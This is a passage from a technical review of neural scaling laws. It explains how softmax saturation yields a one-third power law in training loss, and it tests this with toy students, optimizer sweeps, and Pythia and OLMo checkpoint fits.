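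Inspecting the trained matrices showed that, after 1,000 units of training time, the model without superposition had learned about 400 features and barely started on the others. With superposition, the random compression mixes common and rare features in every dimension, and the model learned all 1,024 features at similar rates.

The exponent near 1 was measured rather than derived, using fits to the middle of each curve with the random matrix held fixed and squared error as the loss. It is three times the exponent that Liu and Gore propose for language models, which rely heavily on superposition. Learning features in parallel cannot explain the power law on its own, because features that all decay at the same rate produce an exponential. Chen and colleagues analyzed two linear approximations that help explain why mixing speeds up the slow features, but the exponent near 1 appeared only when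 the bias and the ReLU were included.

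## Power laws produced by softmax and cross-entropy

Most of the theories so far derive the power law in the loss from a power law in the data or the target. Liu and colleagues instead derive it from the output layer of a classifier or language model. For each class, or each token in the vocabulary, this layer computes a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits y_i into probabilities:

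q_i = e^(y_i) / Σ e^(y_j), summed over all classes j

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 2 above another's is 7.4 times as probable, and one whose logit is 10 above is about 22,000 times as probable. A network therefore has to produce widely spread logits to put nearly all the probability on one token. The logit scale s is the standard deviation of the logits, and a larger s gives a more peaked distribution. The power law arises because gradient descent increases s more slowly as s grows.

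### The one-third law

Liu and colleagues study a teacher and a student network, each with a single layer of weights followed by a softmax. The student starts with all weights at zero and learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on random inputs. The inputs stand for the activity in a language model's last hidden layer, and the classes stand for its vocabulary. The loss is the cross-entropy minus the teacher's entropy, so all of it is reducible. The teacher's logit scale, s*, determines how peaked its probabilities are.

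The equations for the full set of weights have no exact solution in general. The researchers therefore assume that the student's weights always point in the same direction as the teacher's and differ only in size. Each logit of this aligned student is s/s* times the teacher's, and training only has to raise s from 0 to s*. The assumption is plausible if the initial weights are small, because one update can turn a small weight vector a long way. The student then finds the right direction early, and after that its weights only have to grow. Plots of the weights during training showed roughly this pattern.

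The loss of an aligned student is easiest to calculate when the teacher gives one class practically all the probability. Let g be the gap between the two largest logits, measured in units of the logit scale. The student's gap is s·g. If all classes except the top two are negligible, the student gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−sg)), so its loss is ln(1 + e^(−sg)). At s = 10, this is 0.00005 nats for an input with a gap of 1, 0.31 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.69 for a gap of 0. Almost all the loss comes from ambiguous inputs, whose gap is not much larger than 1/s.

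Let ρ(g) be the probability density of the gap across inputs. Averaging the loss over all inputs and substituting z = sg gives

L(s) = ∫ ρ(g) ln(1 + e^(−sg)) dg ≈ (ρ(0)/s) ∫ ln(1 + e^(−z)) dz = π²ρ(0)/(12s)

The loss is proportional to 1/s because doubling s halves the share of inputs that remain ambiguous. The formula depends on the data only through ρ(0), the density of inputs on which two classes tie. This density must not be zero. Liu and colleagues think natural text meets this condition because, for example, a sentence about someone's favorite pet could continue equally well with "dog" or "cat".

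Differentiating the loss shows that the gradient is proportional to 1/s². Gradient flow therefore increases s at the rate

ds/dτ = C/s²

where C is a constant. Multiplying by s² and integrating gives s³ ≈ 3Cτ, and so

s ∝ τ^(1/3), L ∝ 1/s ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Halving the reducible loss requires doubling s, which takes eight times the dynamic time. Reducing it to a tenth takes a thousand times as long. The exponent does not depend on any spectral or task exponent.

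### Where the law holds

With a finite target scale, the power law covers only part of training. If both s and s* are large, Liu and colleagues' expansion of the loss simplifies to

L ≈ (c/s)(1 − s/s*)²

where c is a constant. When s is a tenth of s*, the loss is 81% of c/s, so the power law is still a fair approximation. When s is half of s*, the loss is only 25% of c/s. Closer to the target, the loss is proportional to the squared distance (s* − s)², and s approaches s* exponentially.

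The law also fails at the beginning. With n classes, it starts only once s exceeds about √(2 ln n), the typical size of the largest of n standard normal numbers. For 128 classes, this is about 3.1. Below this threshold, the student spreads its probability over many classes, and the loss falls linearly with τ from about ln n. Liu and colleagues call the range between these limits the intermediate regime.

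If the target is flat, meaning that s* itself is below about √(2 ln n), there is no intermediate regime. For small logits the softmax is nearly linear, and the loss is approximately ½(s* − s)². Gradient descent then closes the gap at a rate proportional to its size:

ds/dτ = (s* − s)/n

The gap shrinks as e^(−τ/n) and the loss as e^(−2τ/n). With 128 classes, the loss falls to 14% of its previous value every 128 units of dynamic time. A linear model whose features all have the same variance has the same exponential decay.

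### Tests in small networks

Liu and colleagues trained students with 32 inputs and 128 classes on eight target scales from about 0.6 to 600. For flat targets, the loss curve kept steepening on logarithmic axes, as an exponential does, but for peaked targets the curves became straight lines with nearly the same slope.

They also checked the derivation step by step. In a numerical calculation for an aligned student with s* = 100, the loss fell as s^(−1.15) and the gradient as s^(−2.26), compared with predicted powers of −1 and −2. Together, the measured powers imply a time exponent of 0.35, close to the predicted one-third, so the two deviations largely cancel. In training with Adam at the best learning rate, the loss fell with an exponent of about one-third and s grew as τ^0.38.

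The one-third law appeared even when the student started with large weights in random directions instead of aligned with the teacher's. The loss first dropped sharply while the weights turned toward the teacher's, and s often shrank. The curves then followed the law. The law also held when the learning rate rose and then decayed during training, as long as the loss was plotted against dynamic time. At the end of those runs, s reached s*, and the loss fell faster than the power law, as the theory predicts.

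The researchers also built power laws into the data, with exponents from 0 to 2, in either the teacher's weights or the input variances. The loss exponent stayed at about one-third. They then removed the softmax and trained the same layer with squared error on the logits. With equal input variances, the loss fell exponentially. With variances falling as k^(−2), the loss exponent was close to 1/2, as the linear formula (b−1)/b gives for b = 2. In this network, the softmax determines whether the data can influence the exponent. Liu and Gore generalize this result, hypothesizing that changing the data or architecture of current networks alters only the coefficients of their scaling laws.

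The one-third law also appeared in a six-layer student that imitated a 128-layer teacher, once the target was peaked enough. A small network trained to classify handwritten digits had an exponent of 0.35.

The aligned-student argument does not explain every case. With strong weight decay, s almost stopped growing while the loss kept falling as τ^(−1/3), so the improvement must have come from weights turning toward the teacher's direction. Liu and colleagues suspect that gradients vanish as a power law in all directions when the target is peaked, but they have not derived this. Their derivation for the aligned student also assumes gradient flow, and Lee and colleagues find that the exponent within a run can differ from one-third under Adam.

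### Learning only near the boundaries

Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, solve a similar model without assuming alignment. Their student learns from fresh batches of random inputs, and the labels are hard, meaning that the teacher names only its top class. If the inputs have very many dimensions, two numbers describe the student's progress:

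student's logit = s · (teacher's logit) + √Δ · (random error)

The teacher's logit and the random error each have variance 1. The part of the student's logit scale that follows the teacher is s, and Δ is the variance of the part that does not. Kühn and colleagues prove that s grows without limit while Δ stays bounded, so the student eventually aligns with the teacher whatever the student's initial weights.

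The inputs on which the teacher's top two classes tie form boundaries in the input space. Far from these boundaries, the student's predictions are already correct and nearly certain, so examples there hardly change the weights. Only examples in a thin layer around each boundary still contribute. The thickness of this layer and the share of inputs inside it are both proportional to 1/s, so they shrink as training continues. Each example in the layer also increases s only in proportion to its gap, which is also about 1/s. The product of these two factors makes the growth rate of s proportional to 1/s², which gives the one-third law.

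For the loss and the test error (the fraction of new inputs that the student misclassifies), Kühn and colleagues find

L ≈ (A/s)(π²/6 + Δ), error ≈ B√Δ/s

where A and B depend only on the number of classes. The formula for the error fills a gap in Liu and colleagues' theory. An exactly aligned student ranks the classes as the teacher does, so its test error is zero however small s is. Its loss comes entirely from being insufficiently certain.

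A real student also makes mistakes, because its weights point slightly away from the teacher's. It misclassifies an input when the random error in its logits outweighs s times the gap, which happens in an even thinner layer of thickness √Δ/s. Gradient noise from each small batch pushes the weights in random directions, and later updates pull them back. Both effects come from examples near the boundaries, so both weaken as 1/s, and Δ settles at a constant level where they balance. With Δ constant, the layer thins only as 1/s, so the classification error is also proportional to 1/s and falls as τ^(−1/3).

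Without gradient noise, Δ would vanish and the error would fall faster than any power of training time, but the loss would still follow the one-third law. The loss and the error therefore have the same exponent for different reasons. At small learning rates, the constant level of Δ is about 0.19 times the learning rate divided by the batch size. A batch 16 times larger therefore reduces the error after a given number of steps by a factor of about 4, but hardly changes the loss.

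In simulations with three classes and 500 input dimensions, the measured curves matched the predicted exponents and coefficients. With up to 100 classes, the exponents were the same, but the power law began later. Giving the inputs a power-law spectrum also lengthened the early phase without visibly changing the later decline. A run that ends too early can therefore show a different slope, even if the loss would eventually follow the one-third law.

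The derivation requires hard labels. If the labels are noisy or the teacher assigns substantial probability to several classes, some of the error never disappears and can hide the power law. Kühn and colleagues saw this when they trained a single layer on features from a pretrained image network. The error declined roughly as predicted with labels generated by a teacher, but with the images' real labels it leveled off before a clear power law appeared. A network trained on handwritten digits, which have few ambiguous labels, showed declines in both loss and error compatible with an exponent of one-third.

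### What learning-rate decay does

Since gradient noise sustains the test error, lowering the learning rate during training should reduce it. Suppose the learning rate falls as t^(−γ), where t is the number of steps and γ is between 0 and 1. Dynamic time τ then grows only as t^(1−γ). The loss still follows τ^(−1/3), so it falls as t^(−(1−γ)/3). The test error has an additional factor because √Δ shrinks with the square root of the learning rate, so the error falls as t^(−(2+γ)/6).

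| Decay of the learning rate | Exponent of the loss | Exponent of the test error | Loss reduction from 100 times the steps | Error reduction from 100 times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4.6-fold | 4.6-fold |
| γ = 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/12 | 2.2-fold | 6.8-fold |
| γ just below 1 | Close to 0 | Close to 1/2 | Hardly any | Almost 10-fold |

Learning-rate decay makes the loss fall more slowly because the loss depends mainly on how far s has grown, and smaller steps slow that growth. Less noise slightly lowers the power law's coefficient but does not improve its exponent.

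At γ = 1, the learning rate falls too fast for training to remove the old noise, and the error eventually declines more slowly than any power law. Kühn and colleagues' simulations still showed an exponent near 1/2, so an experiment over the range they tested would not reveal the slowdown. If γ is above 1, the total dynamic time is finite, and both loss and error stop falling at nonzero values.

These results concern very long runs on noiseless labels with plain stochastic gradient descent. They show that a schedule can improve a model's choices while slowing the improvement of its probabilities, but they do not give the best schedule for a language model.

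### When rare subtasks hide the law

The experiments that gave the data a power law all used a single classification task. Real data may contain many tasks of very different frequency, as in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. Kühn and colleagues consider this case with a student that has a separate classifier for each subtask and trains it only on examples of that subtask. If the frequency of subtask k is proportional to k^(−b), an estimate of the total error gives

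error ∝ t^(−min(1/3, (b−1)/b))

Each subtask that the student has practiced enough follows the one-third law. Subtasks it has rarely or never encountered add an error that falls with the exponent (b−1)/b, as in the quantization model. The slower decline dominates the total, so the total follows the one-third law when b is above 1.5. If b is 2, for example, the second exponent is 1/2 and the one-third law dominates. If b is 1.4, the second exponent is 0.29, and the total falls with that exponent even though every practiced subtask follows the one-third law.

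The softmax mechanism therefore limits how fast the loss can fall, but it doesn't guarantee an exponent of one-third. If the tail of rare tasks is heavy enough, the exponent depends on the data again. Word frequencies have a b close to 1, well inside the range where this happens, although it is unclear whether words should count as subtasks.

A student with capacity for only a limited number of subtasks, however, eventually gets enough training on all of them, and its error then approaches a floor as t^(−1/3). Kühn and colleagues suggest that language models of fixed size may be in this situation after training on a large amount of text, but they acknowledge that a fit to the total error cannot confirm it.

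### Fits to Pythia and OLMo

The one-third law can apply to language models only if next-token distributions are peaked. Liu and colleagues argue that they are, based on Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of 1.69 nats for the irreducible loss, which is an upper limit on the average entropy of the next token. With 32,000 normally distributed logits, an entropy that low requires a logit scale of about 6.9, which is above the boundary of the peaked regime, √(2 ln 32,000), or about 4.6.

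The entropy makes the mechanism possible but does not show that it lasts long enough to produce the measured curves. The power law needs a range of s well above 4.6 and well below s*, and if s* were only 6.9 there would be almost no such range. Because 1.69 nats is an upper limit, the true target could be more peaked. Real logits are also not normally distributed.

For a direct test, Liu and colleagues measured the loss of four Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 2 million tokens of web text. They used 13 checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training) and excluded the first two, from steps 128 and 256, because the loss there followed a different curve. To the other 11 they fitted

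L = c·τ^(−α) + L_sat

separately for each model, where L_sat is its saturated loss. The exponents α were all close to one-third. After subtracting the saturated losses, the researchers found that the curves for all four sizes nearly coincided. A single power law in dynamic time accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the remaining loss, compared with 93% for a power law in steps. This difference supports τ as the better measure of training time.

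The same fit to three OLMo-2 models, another openly published family, gave these exponents, as *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* reports:

| Model | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion parameters | 0.36 |

Each fit has three adjustable parameters and few points, and nobody can measure the saturated loss independently. Kühn and colleagues reproduced the Pythia exponents but found that moving either end of the fitted range by one checkpoint could change them by considerably more than the fit's statistical uncertainty. Developers have published few complete sets of checkpoints, so the direct evidence comes from only two model families. Pythia, however, has 154 checkpoints per model, which would allow much denser fits.

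Even a precise exponent of one-third would not identify the mechanism, because a linear model with fixed features gives the same value if a and b are both 1.5. Logit growth is a more specific test, since the softmax theory predicts that too. In Pythia, the scale of the output logits at first grew with an exponent near one-third, as predicted, but then stopped growing while the loss continued to fall along the same power law.

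An aligned student would have stopped improving at that point. Liu and colleagues compare Pythia with their weight-decay experiment, in which the loss also kept falling after s had stopped growing. Pythia's developers used substantial weight decay, but the comparison relies on the part of the one-third law that has no derivation.

Kühn and colleagues also examined how often Pythia's most probable token differed from the actual next token. They expected this error to depend on both dynamic time τ and the current learning rate η, which they combined as τ/η^(3/2). From step 2,000 to step 79,000, the error above a floor followed a power law in this variable. The exponent was compatible with one-third for the 12-billion-parameter model, and the power law was somewhat steeper for two smaller models. They do not know why the smaller models differ. The choice of variable is only a guess for Pythia,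 because its developers did not use the plain stochastic gradient descent that the theory assumes.

### The softmax inside attention

A language model applies a softmax in each of its attention heads as well as at its output. For each token, a head computes a score for that token and every earlier one, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much the head uses each token. To concentrate on one token, the head needs widely spread scores, just as the output layer does when it predicts a token with near-certainty.

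*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, from September 2026, examines whether such an inner softmax can slow the whole network. In its toy model, a gate uses a softmax to weight eight transformations of the input, much as attention weights earlier tokens. An output layer then uses another softmax to choose among 128 classes. The researchers varied the target logit scale of each softmax from 1 to 1,000. The loss followed the one-third law whenever at least one softmax had a peaked target, and could fall much faster when neither did.

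When only the gate had a peaked target, the output logits soon stopped growing while the gate's logits kept growing as τ^(1/3), so further progress in training depended only on the gate. The one-third law also appeared when the researchers replaced the gate with an ordinary attention head.

An inner softmax affects the final loss only through the layers after it, so the cross-entropy calculation does not apply to it directly. The paper proves that the 1/s law holds for a much wider class of losses. In the earlier integral, ln(1 + e^(−z)) gives the loss of an input whose student gap is z. Any other loss function λ(z) that falls exponentially or faster gives

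L(s) ≈ (ρ(0)/s) ∫ λ(z) dz

Replacing cross-entropy with another loss, such as squared error between the probabilities, changes the coefficient but not the power of s. The theorem covers losses that vanish only when student and teacher agree and whose gradient remains bounded, and it still assumes an aligned student and a nonzero density of ties. The one-third law therefore does not require cross-entropy. It does not require softmax either, because the loss followed the same law with gates built from sigmoid or tanh functions, whose outputs also level off for large inputs. The mechanism needs a function that saturates and data that contain ambiguous cases. The earlier experiment with squared error on the logits is consistent with this, because it removed the softmax and left a purely linear layer, which does not saturate.

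In Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, many attention heads produced distributions peaked enough for the theory to apply, especially in the later layers. For most heads, the measured density of ties was above zero. Late in training, the logits of the more peaked heads grew roughly as τ^(1/3), although the researchers only compared this growth with a reference line of slope one-third and did not fit an exponent. The output layer's logits had stopped growing by then, so attention may explain why the loss continued to fall.

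The pattern in OLMo-2 was less uniform. In the 13-billion-parameter model, heads in the later layers were barely in the peaked regime, if at all, and the most peaked heads were in early layers. The logits of one of these early heads, in layer 1, grew as predicted. According to the theory, one slow softmax anywhere in the network is enough to give the total loss a power-law tail with exponent one-third, but its contribution could be too small to notice.

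The researchers also trained a new copy of Pythia's 160-million-parameter architecture to match the trained model's output logits using squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. If that softmax alone caused the slow decline in loss, both the logits and the loss should have converged quickly. The output logits did stop growing, but the attention logits in some heads kept growing at about the one-third rate, and the late loss was consistent with a one-third power law above a floor. The output softmax therefore cannot be the only cause.

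This experiment does not prove that attention is the cause. Of the 12 saved checkpoints, the loss fit uses only those from after the output logits had leveled off, and the researchers chose that point by eye. Rare subtasks or weak features could also slow the fall in loss while attention logits grow. A stricter test would reduce how sharply attention has to concentrate and measure whether the loss then falls faster than τ^(−1/3).

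## The exponent within one run and the exponent across tuned runs

The one-third law for gradient flow describes how the loss falls during a single run. Someone planning a run usually needs the tuned envelope, which is the lowest loss for each amount of data. Lee and colleagues show that the two curves can have different exponents in the same model. In their one-layer softmax network, the shape of the loss curve in a single run depends on the optimizer, but the tuned envelope falls with an exponent near one-third under almost every optimizer they tried.

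### Weights that are too small or point the wrong way

The student network has 32 inputs and 128 classes. Its training labels give only the teacher's top class, as in Kühn and colleagues' model, and every batch is new. With such labels, the student can always lower its loss by increasing its logit scale s, which makes its predictions more certain. In this network, s is proportional to the overall size of the weights. For each optimizer, Lee and colleagues did 128 training runs of 10,000 steps, one for each combination of 16 learning rates and 8 batch sizes.

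Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the loss fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.34 at every learning rate. Under Adam, the loss curves bent, so no single exponent described them.

To explain the difference, the researchers split the loss into two parts. The radial loss is what would remain if the student's weights pointed exactly in the teacher's direction but kept their current size, and it exists because the weights are still too small. The tangential loss is the rest, and comes from weights that point slightly the wrong way. Each part followed its own power law, with an exponent that depended on the optimizer but not on the learning rate or batch size.

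| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Radial exponent α_r, within a run | 0.35 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.03 |
| Tangential exponent α_t, within a run | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.01 |
| Optimal data exponent, across tuned runs | 0.341 ± 0.001 | 0.341 ± 0.003 |

Under SGD, both parts fall at nearly the same rate, so their sum looks like one power law. Under Adam, the number of steps must grow about fourfold to halve the radial loss and several thousandfold to halve the tangential loss. An Adam run therefore improves quickly at first and slows down once most of its loss is tangential. The slowdown comes sooner at a higher learning rate, which makes the weights grow faster but also adds more noise to their direction.

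### Why tuning leads back to one-third

The derivation needs one quantity that describes the optimizer. Let h be the effective step size per example: the learning rate divided by the batch size, times the factor by which the optimizer rescales the gradient. Let D be the number of examples seen so far. As in the one-third law, the radial loss is proportional to 1/s and its gradient to 1/s², so the logit scale grows at the rate

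ds/dD ∝ h/s²

The tangential loss comes from gradient noise. In Kühn and colleagues' solution for SGD, the variance of the misaligned part of the logits settles at a level roughly proportional to h, which adds a loss proportional to that variance divided by s. Lee and colleagues derive the same form for optimizers that rescale the gradient:

L_t ∝ h/s

Combining the two relations removes h and leaves L_t ∝ s·ds/dD. If s grows as a power of D, its growth rate is proportional to s/D, and so

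L_t ∝ s²/D

Within a run at a fixed batch size, D is proportional to the number of steps. A radial exponent of α_r means that s grows as D^(α_r), so the tangential loss changes as D^(2α_r − 1). Its exponent is therefore α_t = 1 − 2α_r, or

2α_r + α_t = 1

An optimizer that makes the weights grow faster must correct their direction more slowly. The measured exponents add up to 1.03 for SGD and 1.04 for Adam. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the excess over 1 to the radial loss, which falls slightly faster than 1/s until s is very large.

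The same relation gives the tuned exponent. For a fixed amount of data, choosing the learning rate amounts to choosing how large s is at the end of training. The final loss is

L = c₁/s + c₂s²/D

with constants c₁ and c₂. A larger s lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives c₁/s = 2c₂s²/D. At the best learning rate, the radial loss is therefore twice the tangential loss, s is proportional to D^(1/3), and

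L* ∝ D^(−1/3)

With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1/2 and D = 1,000, the best s is 10, which gives a loss of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. An s of 5 gives 0.21 and an s of 20 gives 0.25. With eight times the data, the best s doubles to 20 and the loss halves to 0.075. The optimizer can change c₂, and therefore the law's coefficient, but not its exponent.

This calculation ignores how misalignment speeds up the growth of the weights and makes the gradient noisier. Including these effects changes the balance a little but not the exponent of one-third. For SGD, the corrected theory has no adjustable parameters. It predicts that the tangential loss makes up 30.1% of the tuned loss and that the best learning rate is 0.0637 times the batch size. Lee and colleagues measured a share of 29.6%, and best learning rates of 0.0625 and 0.0645 times the batch size in two sets of runs.

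### Why longer Adam runs need smaller steps

The radial loss is proportional to 1/s and the tangential loss to h/s, so the ratio of tangential to radial loss is proportional to h. A tuned run must therefore end with h at the same value regardless of how much data it uses. For SGD, h is the learning rate divided by the batch size, so the best learning rate should be proportional to the batch size and independent of D. In the experiments, it grew as the batch size to the power 0.97 and hardly changed with D.

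Adam divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared values. That average shrinks as 1/s, in proportion to the share of inputs near a boundary between classes, so dividing by its square root enlarges the steps by a factor of √s. With a constant learning rate, h therefore keeps growing during the run. By the end of a tuned run, s is proportional to D^(1/3), so h would have grown as D^(1/6), and the learning rate has to fall as D^(−1/6) to compensate. By the same reasoning, the best learning rate should grow as the square root of the batch size.

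The measured best learning rate for Adam grew as the batch size to the power 0.59 and fell with data as about D^(−0.25), more steeply than predicted. When Lee and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps instead of 10,000, the exponent late in training was about −0.17, close to the predicted −1/6. They attribute much of the earlier discrepancy to Adam's running average, which lags behind the shrinking gradients.

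The model doesn't reproduce language-model tuning in detail. Bjorck and colleagues (2024) found that the best peak learning rate for language models falls as D^(−0.32) under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. The best peak rate for the one-layer network falls only as about D^(−0.16) with the same schedule.

### Other optimizers

The researchers repeated the sweeps with five more optimizers. Three are versions of Adam, called PowerAdam, that divide by the average squared gradient raised to the power 1/8, 1/4 or 3/8 instead of 1/2. The fourth, Muon, adjusts the update for a whole weight matrix so that the update's singular values are all about equal. The fifth is sign descent with momentum. The table shows the exponents late in the 100,000-step runs, which did not include SGD.

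| Optimizer | α_r | α_t | 2α_r + α_t | Optimal data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerAdam, power 1/8 | 0.358 | 0.280 | 0.996 | 0.334 |
| PowerAdam, power 1/4 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.991 | 0.340 |
| PowerAdam, power 3/8 | 0.397 | 0.192 | 0.986 | 0.335 |
| Adam | 0.415 | 0.154 | 0.985 | 0.336 |
| Muon | 0.421 | 0.118 | 0.960 | 0.330 |

Adam's exponents are closer here to the 2/5 and 1/5 that follow from the √s argument, so the earlier 0.48 and 0.08 describe only a limited stretch of training. Muon is the most informative case because the derivation for the Adam family assumes that the optimizer rescales each weight's gradient separately, and Muon does not.

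The one-third optimum holds for a wide class of optimizers, but sign descent is an exception. In the 10,000-step runs, its tuned exponent was 0.315 when the researchers tuned the batch size along with the learning rate, but only 0.19 at a fixed batch size of 64. In the longer runs, the exponent departed from one-third even with the batch size tuned. Adam's did too when its running average covered only a few steps, which makes its updates resemble those of sign descent.

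Ramani and Jain (2026) report an apparent counterexample for model size in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained linear models on random features and measured how the loss fell as the number of features grew to 5,000. When the k-th input variance fell as k^(−2), the loss exponent was 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for the natural gradient, which corrects for differences in variance. When the variance fell as k^(−3), the exponents were 0.01 and 0.21.

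Ramani and Jain conclude that the optimizer changes the scaling exponent itself. But they computed the natural-gradient result by solving the regression directly, whereas they stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps at every model size. With far more steps, gradient descent would approach nearly the same solution. Their exponents therefore describe the loss after a fixed number of steps, when a larger model gains little from weak features because gradient descent hasn't had time to learn them. These exponents don't show that the best achievable loss depends on the optimizer.

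### Learning-rate schedules

Lee and colleagues also tuned runs with learning-rate schedules, including cosine decay and warmup–stable–decay, which holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and then lowers it to zero. At each data budget, they allowed peak rates up to 2.5 times the best constant rate. The tuned exponents stayed within 0.03 of one-third, but the losses were much lower. At the largest budget, cosine decay to 10% of the peak reduced the loss to 56% of its constant-rate value for SGD and 67% for Adam. Warmup–stable–decay reduced it to 41% of that value for SGD and 51% for Adam.

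A learning-rate schedule helps because a high rate early makes the weights grow, and a low rate at the end removes much of the misalignment. The radial loss would remain even if all the misalignment were removed. With SGD and a capped learning rate, s can grow no faster than D^(1/3), so the radial loss falls as D^(−1/3).

The exponent can change without that limit. When the researchers let the peak rate rise freely and used cosine decay to zero, the tuned exponent was 0.77 for SGD and 0.71 for Adam over the budgets they tested. The best peak rate for SGD rose from 100 to 1,000 as the budget grew, while the best constant rate was 16. Large networks become unstable at such high rates, and nobody has worked out how much of this gain they could get at stable ones.

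These results are compatible with Kühn and colleagues' finding that decaying the learning rate slows the fall of the loss, because their schedule is a fixed function of time within one run. Lee and colleagues stretch the schedule to fit each budget and choose the peak learning rate again, so each point on their curve is the end of a different run.

All this evidence comes from a single layer without weight decay, trained on noiseless labels. The exponent also depends on how often inputs fall close to a boundary. If the density of such inputs shrinks to zero in proportion to the gap between the top two classes, the theory gives a tuned exponent of 1/2 for every optimizer it covers. A power-law spectrum in the inputs had less effect. When the input variances fell as k^(−2), the tuned exponent for SGD was 0.41 over all budgets but 0.34 over the last tenfold increase in data.

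### Two laws that combine into a third

Lee and colleagues use each example once. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves*, study networks trained for hundreds of passes over a fixed dataset. They too find that the optimizer changes the course of training but not the final exponent. They plot test error against the size of the weights, λ, rather than loss against time.

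The first law is that early in training, the error falls as λ^(−γ₁) toward a floor, along the same curve for every dataset size. A network trained on a larger dataset follows this curve further before its error levels off or rises. The second law is that the size of the weights at which the error is lowest grows with the dataset as D^(γ₂), apart from a constant.

To get the error at the end of training, one might substitute the best λ into the first law. But the first law stops holding before the error reaches its minimum. D'Amico and colleagues get around this with a curve collapse. They divide each curve's λ by its best λ and each error by its lowest error, and find that the curves for large datasets coincide. All the curves then reach their minimum at the same point relative to the early power law, so the lowest error must also be proportional to λ^(−γ₁) evaluated at the best λ. Ignoring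 the floor, this gives

lowest error ∝ D^(−γ₁γ₂)

The researchers derive both laws in a perceptron, a single layer that sorts inputs into two classes. It has m weights and learns from D examples that a teacher has labeled. They fix the size of the weights and calculate which direction of the weights minimizes the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy), instead of following training through time.

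An example influences that direction in proportion to 1 − tanh(λu), where u is its margin, a measure of how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. When λ is large, only examples with margins below about 1/λ still matter, so the average squared influence is proportional to 1/λ. The squared angle between student and teacher is proportional to this average divided by D/m, the number of examples per weight. Since the test error is proportional to the angle,

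error ∝ (λD/m)^(−1/2)

The approximation holds when λ is well above 1 and well below D/m. At larger λ, individual examples near the boundary influence the solution too strongly.

The factor (D/m)^(−1/2) is the error of Hebb's rule, the simplest learning rule, which gives every example equal influence. Dividing the error by this factor leaves λ^(−1/2), so γ₁ is 1/2 for the relative error. The best λ is proportional to D/m, so γ₂ is 1. The lowest relative error therefore falls as D^(−1/2), and the error itself falls as 1/D.

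Ordinary training follows these fixed-size solutions approximately. This is the implicit bias in the paper's title, which means that gradient descent tends toward particular solutions although nothing in the loss requires them. While the weights are small, the perceptron behaves like Hebb's rule. At intermediate sizes, its error is close to the lowest any method could achieve. Later it approaches the solution that keeps the training examples as far from the boundary as possible, which has a slightly higher test error. In simulations of ordinary training, γ₁ was 0.49 and γ₂ was 0.96 ± 0.25. A perceptron trained with squared error followed neither law.

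For deep networks, D'Amico and colleagues use spectral complexity to measure λ. This is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input, with a correction for how many directions each layer uses. They trained three types of network on up to 48,000 images from three standard datasets. Each cell below gives the predicted exponent γ₁γ₂, then the exponent fitted directly to the lowest errors.

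| Network | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Residual | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.31 / 0.37 |
| Vision transformer | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.14 / 0.12 |

The agreement is good, although the vision transformer's two values for MNIST differ by more than twice their estimated uncertainty. The agreement mainly confirms that the curves collapse, because the product rule follows from the collapse. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, γ₁ was 0.012 and γ₂ was 18, but the separate exponents mean little because replacing λ with a power of λ would change both and leave their product the same.

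The choice of measure still matters, because four other measures of weight size also made the curves collapse but often gave the wrong product. Weight decay weakened the agreement in one case. At the strongest setting tried for the residual network, the predicted exponent was 0.27 and the measured exponent was 0.53.

The convolutional network had a larger γ₁ and a smaller γ₂ with SGD than with Adam, though their product was the same within the uncertainty. But this product varies widely between datasets and network types, unlike the exponent in Lee and colleagues' model. The two results are compatible because one concerns the loss after a single pass and the other concerns the test error after hundreds of passes.

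### Reading the slope of one run

In Lee and colleagues' model, the slope of a single run at any moment is an average of α_r and α_t, weighted by each part's share of the loss. For an Adam run at a constant learning rate, the first set of measured exponents (0.48 and 0.08) gives these slopes:

| Data seen, relative to the budget that suits the learning rate | Radial share of the loss | Slope of the run |
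|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 93% | 0.45 |
| The same | 67% | 0.35 |
| 100 times | 24% | 0.18 |

Extrapolating from the first row would greatly overestimate the improvement from more data, and extrapolating from the last would underestimate it. Only the middle row comes close to the tuned exponent. This holds beyond the toy model because a run at a constant learning rate can never go below the tuned envelope, so where it touches the envelope, the two curves must have the same slope if both are smooth.

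The loss along a constant-rate run is an upper limit on the tuned loss at each amount of data. The run's slope matches the envelope's exponent only near the budget for which its learning rate is best. Finding that budget requires runs at other learning rates, which already trace part of the envelope. If the learning rate decays, even the local slope is unreliable, because a point in the middle of the schedule is not the end of a run planned for that budget. For networks trained with multiple passes over a fixed dataset, one run can show γ₁, but measuring γ₂ requires several dataset sizes.

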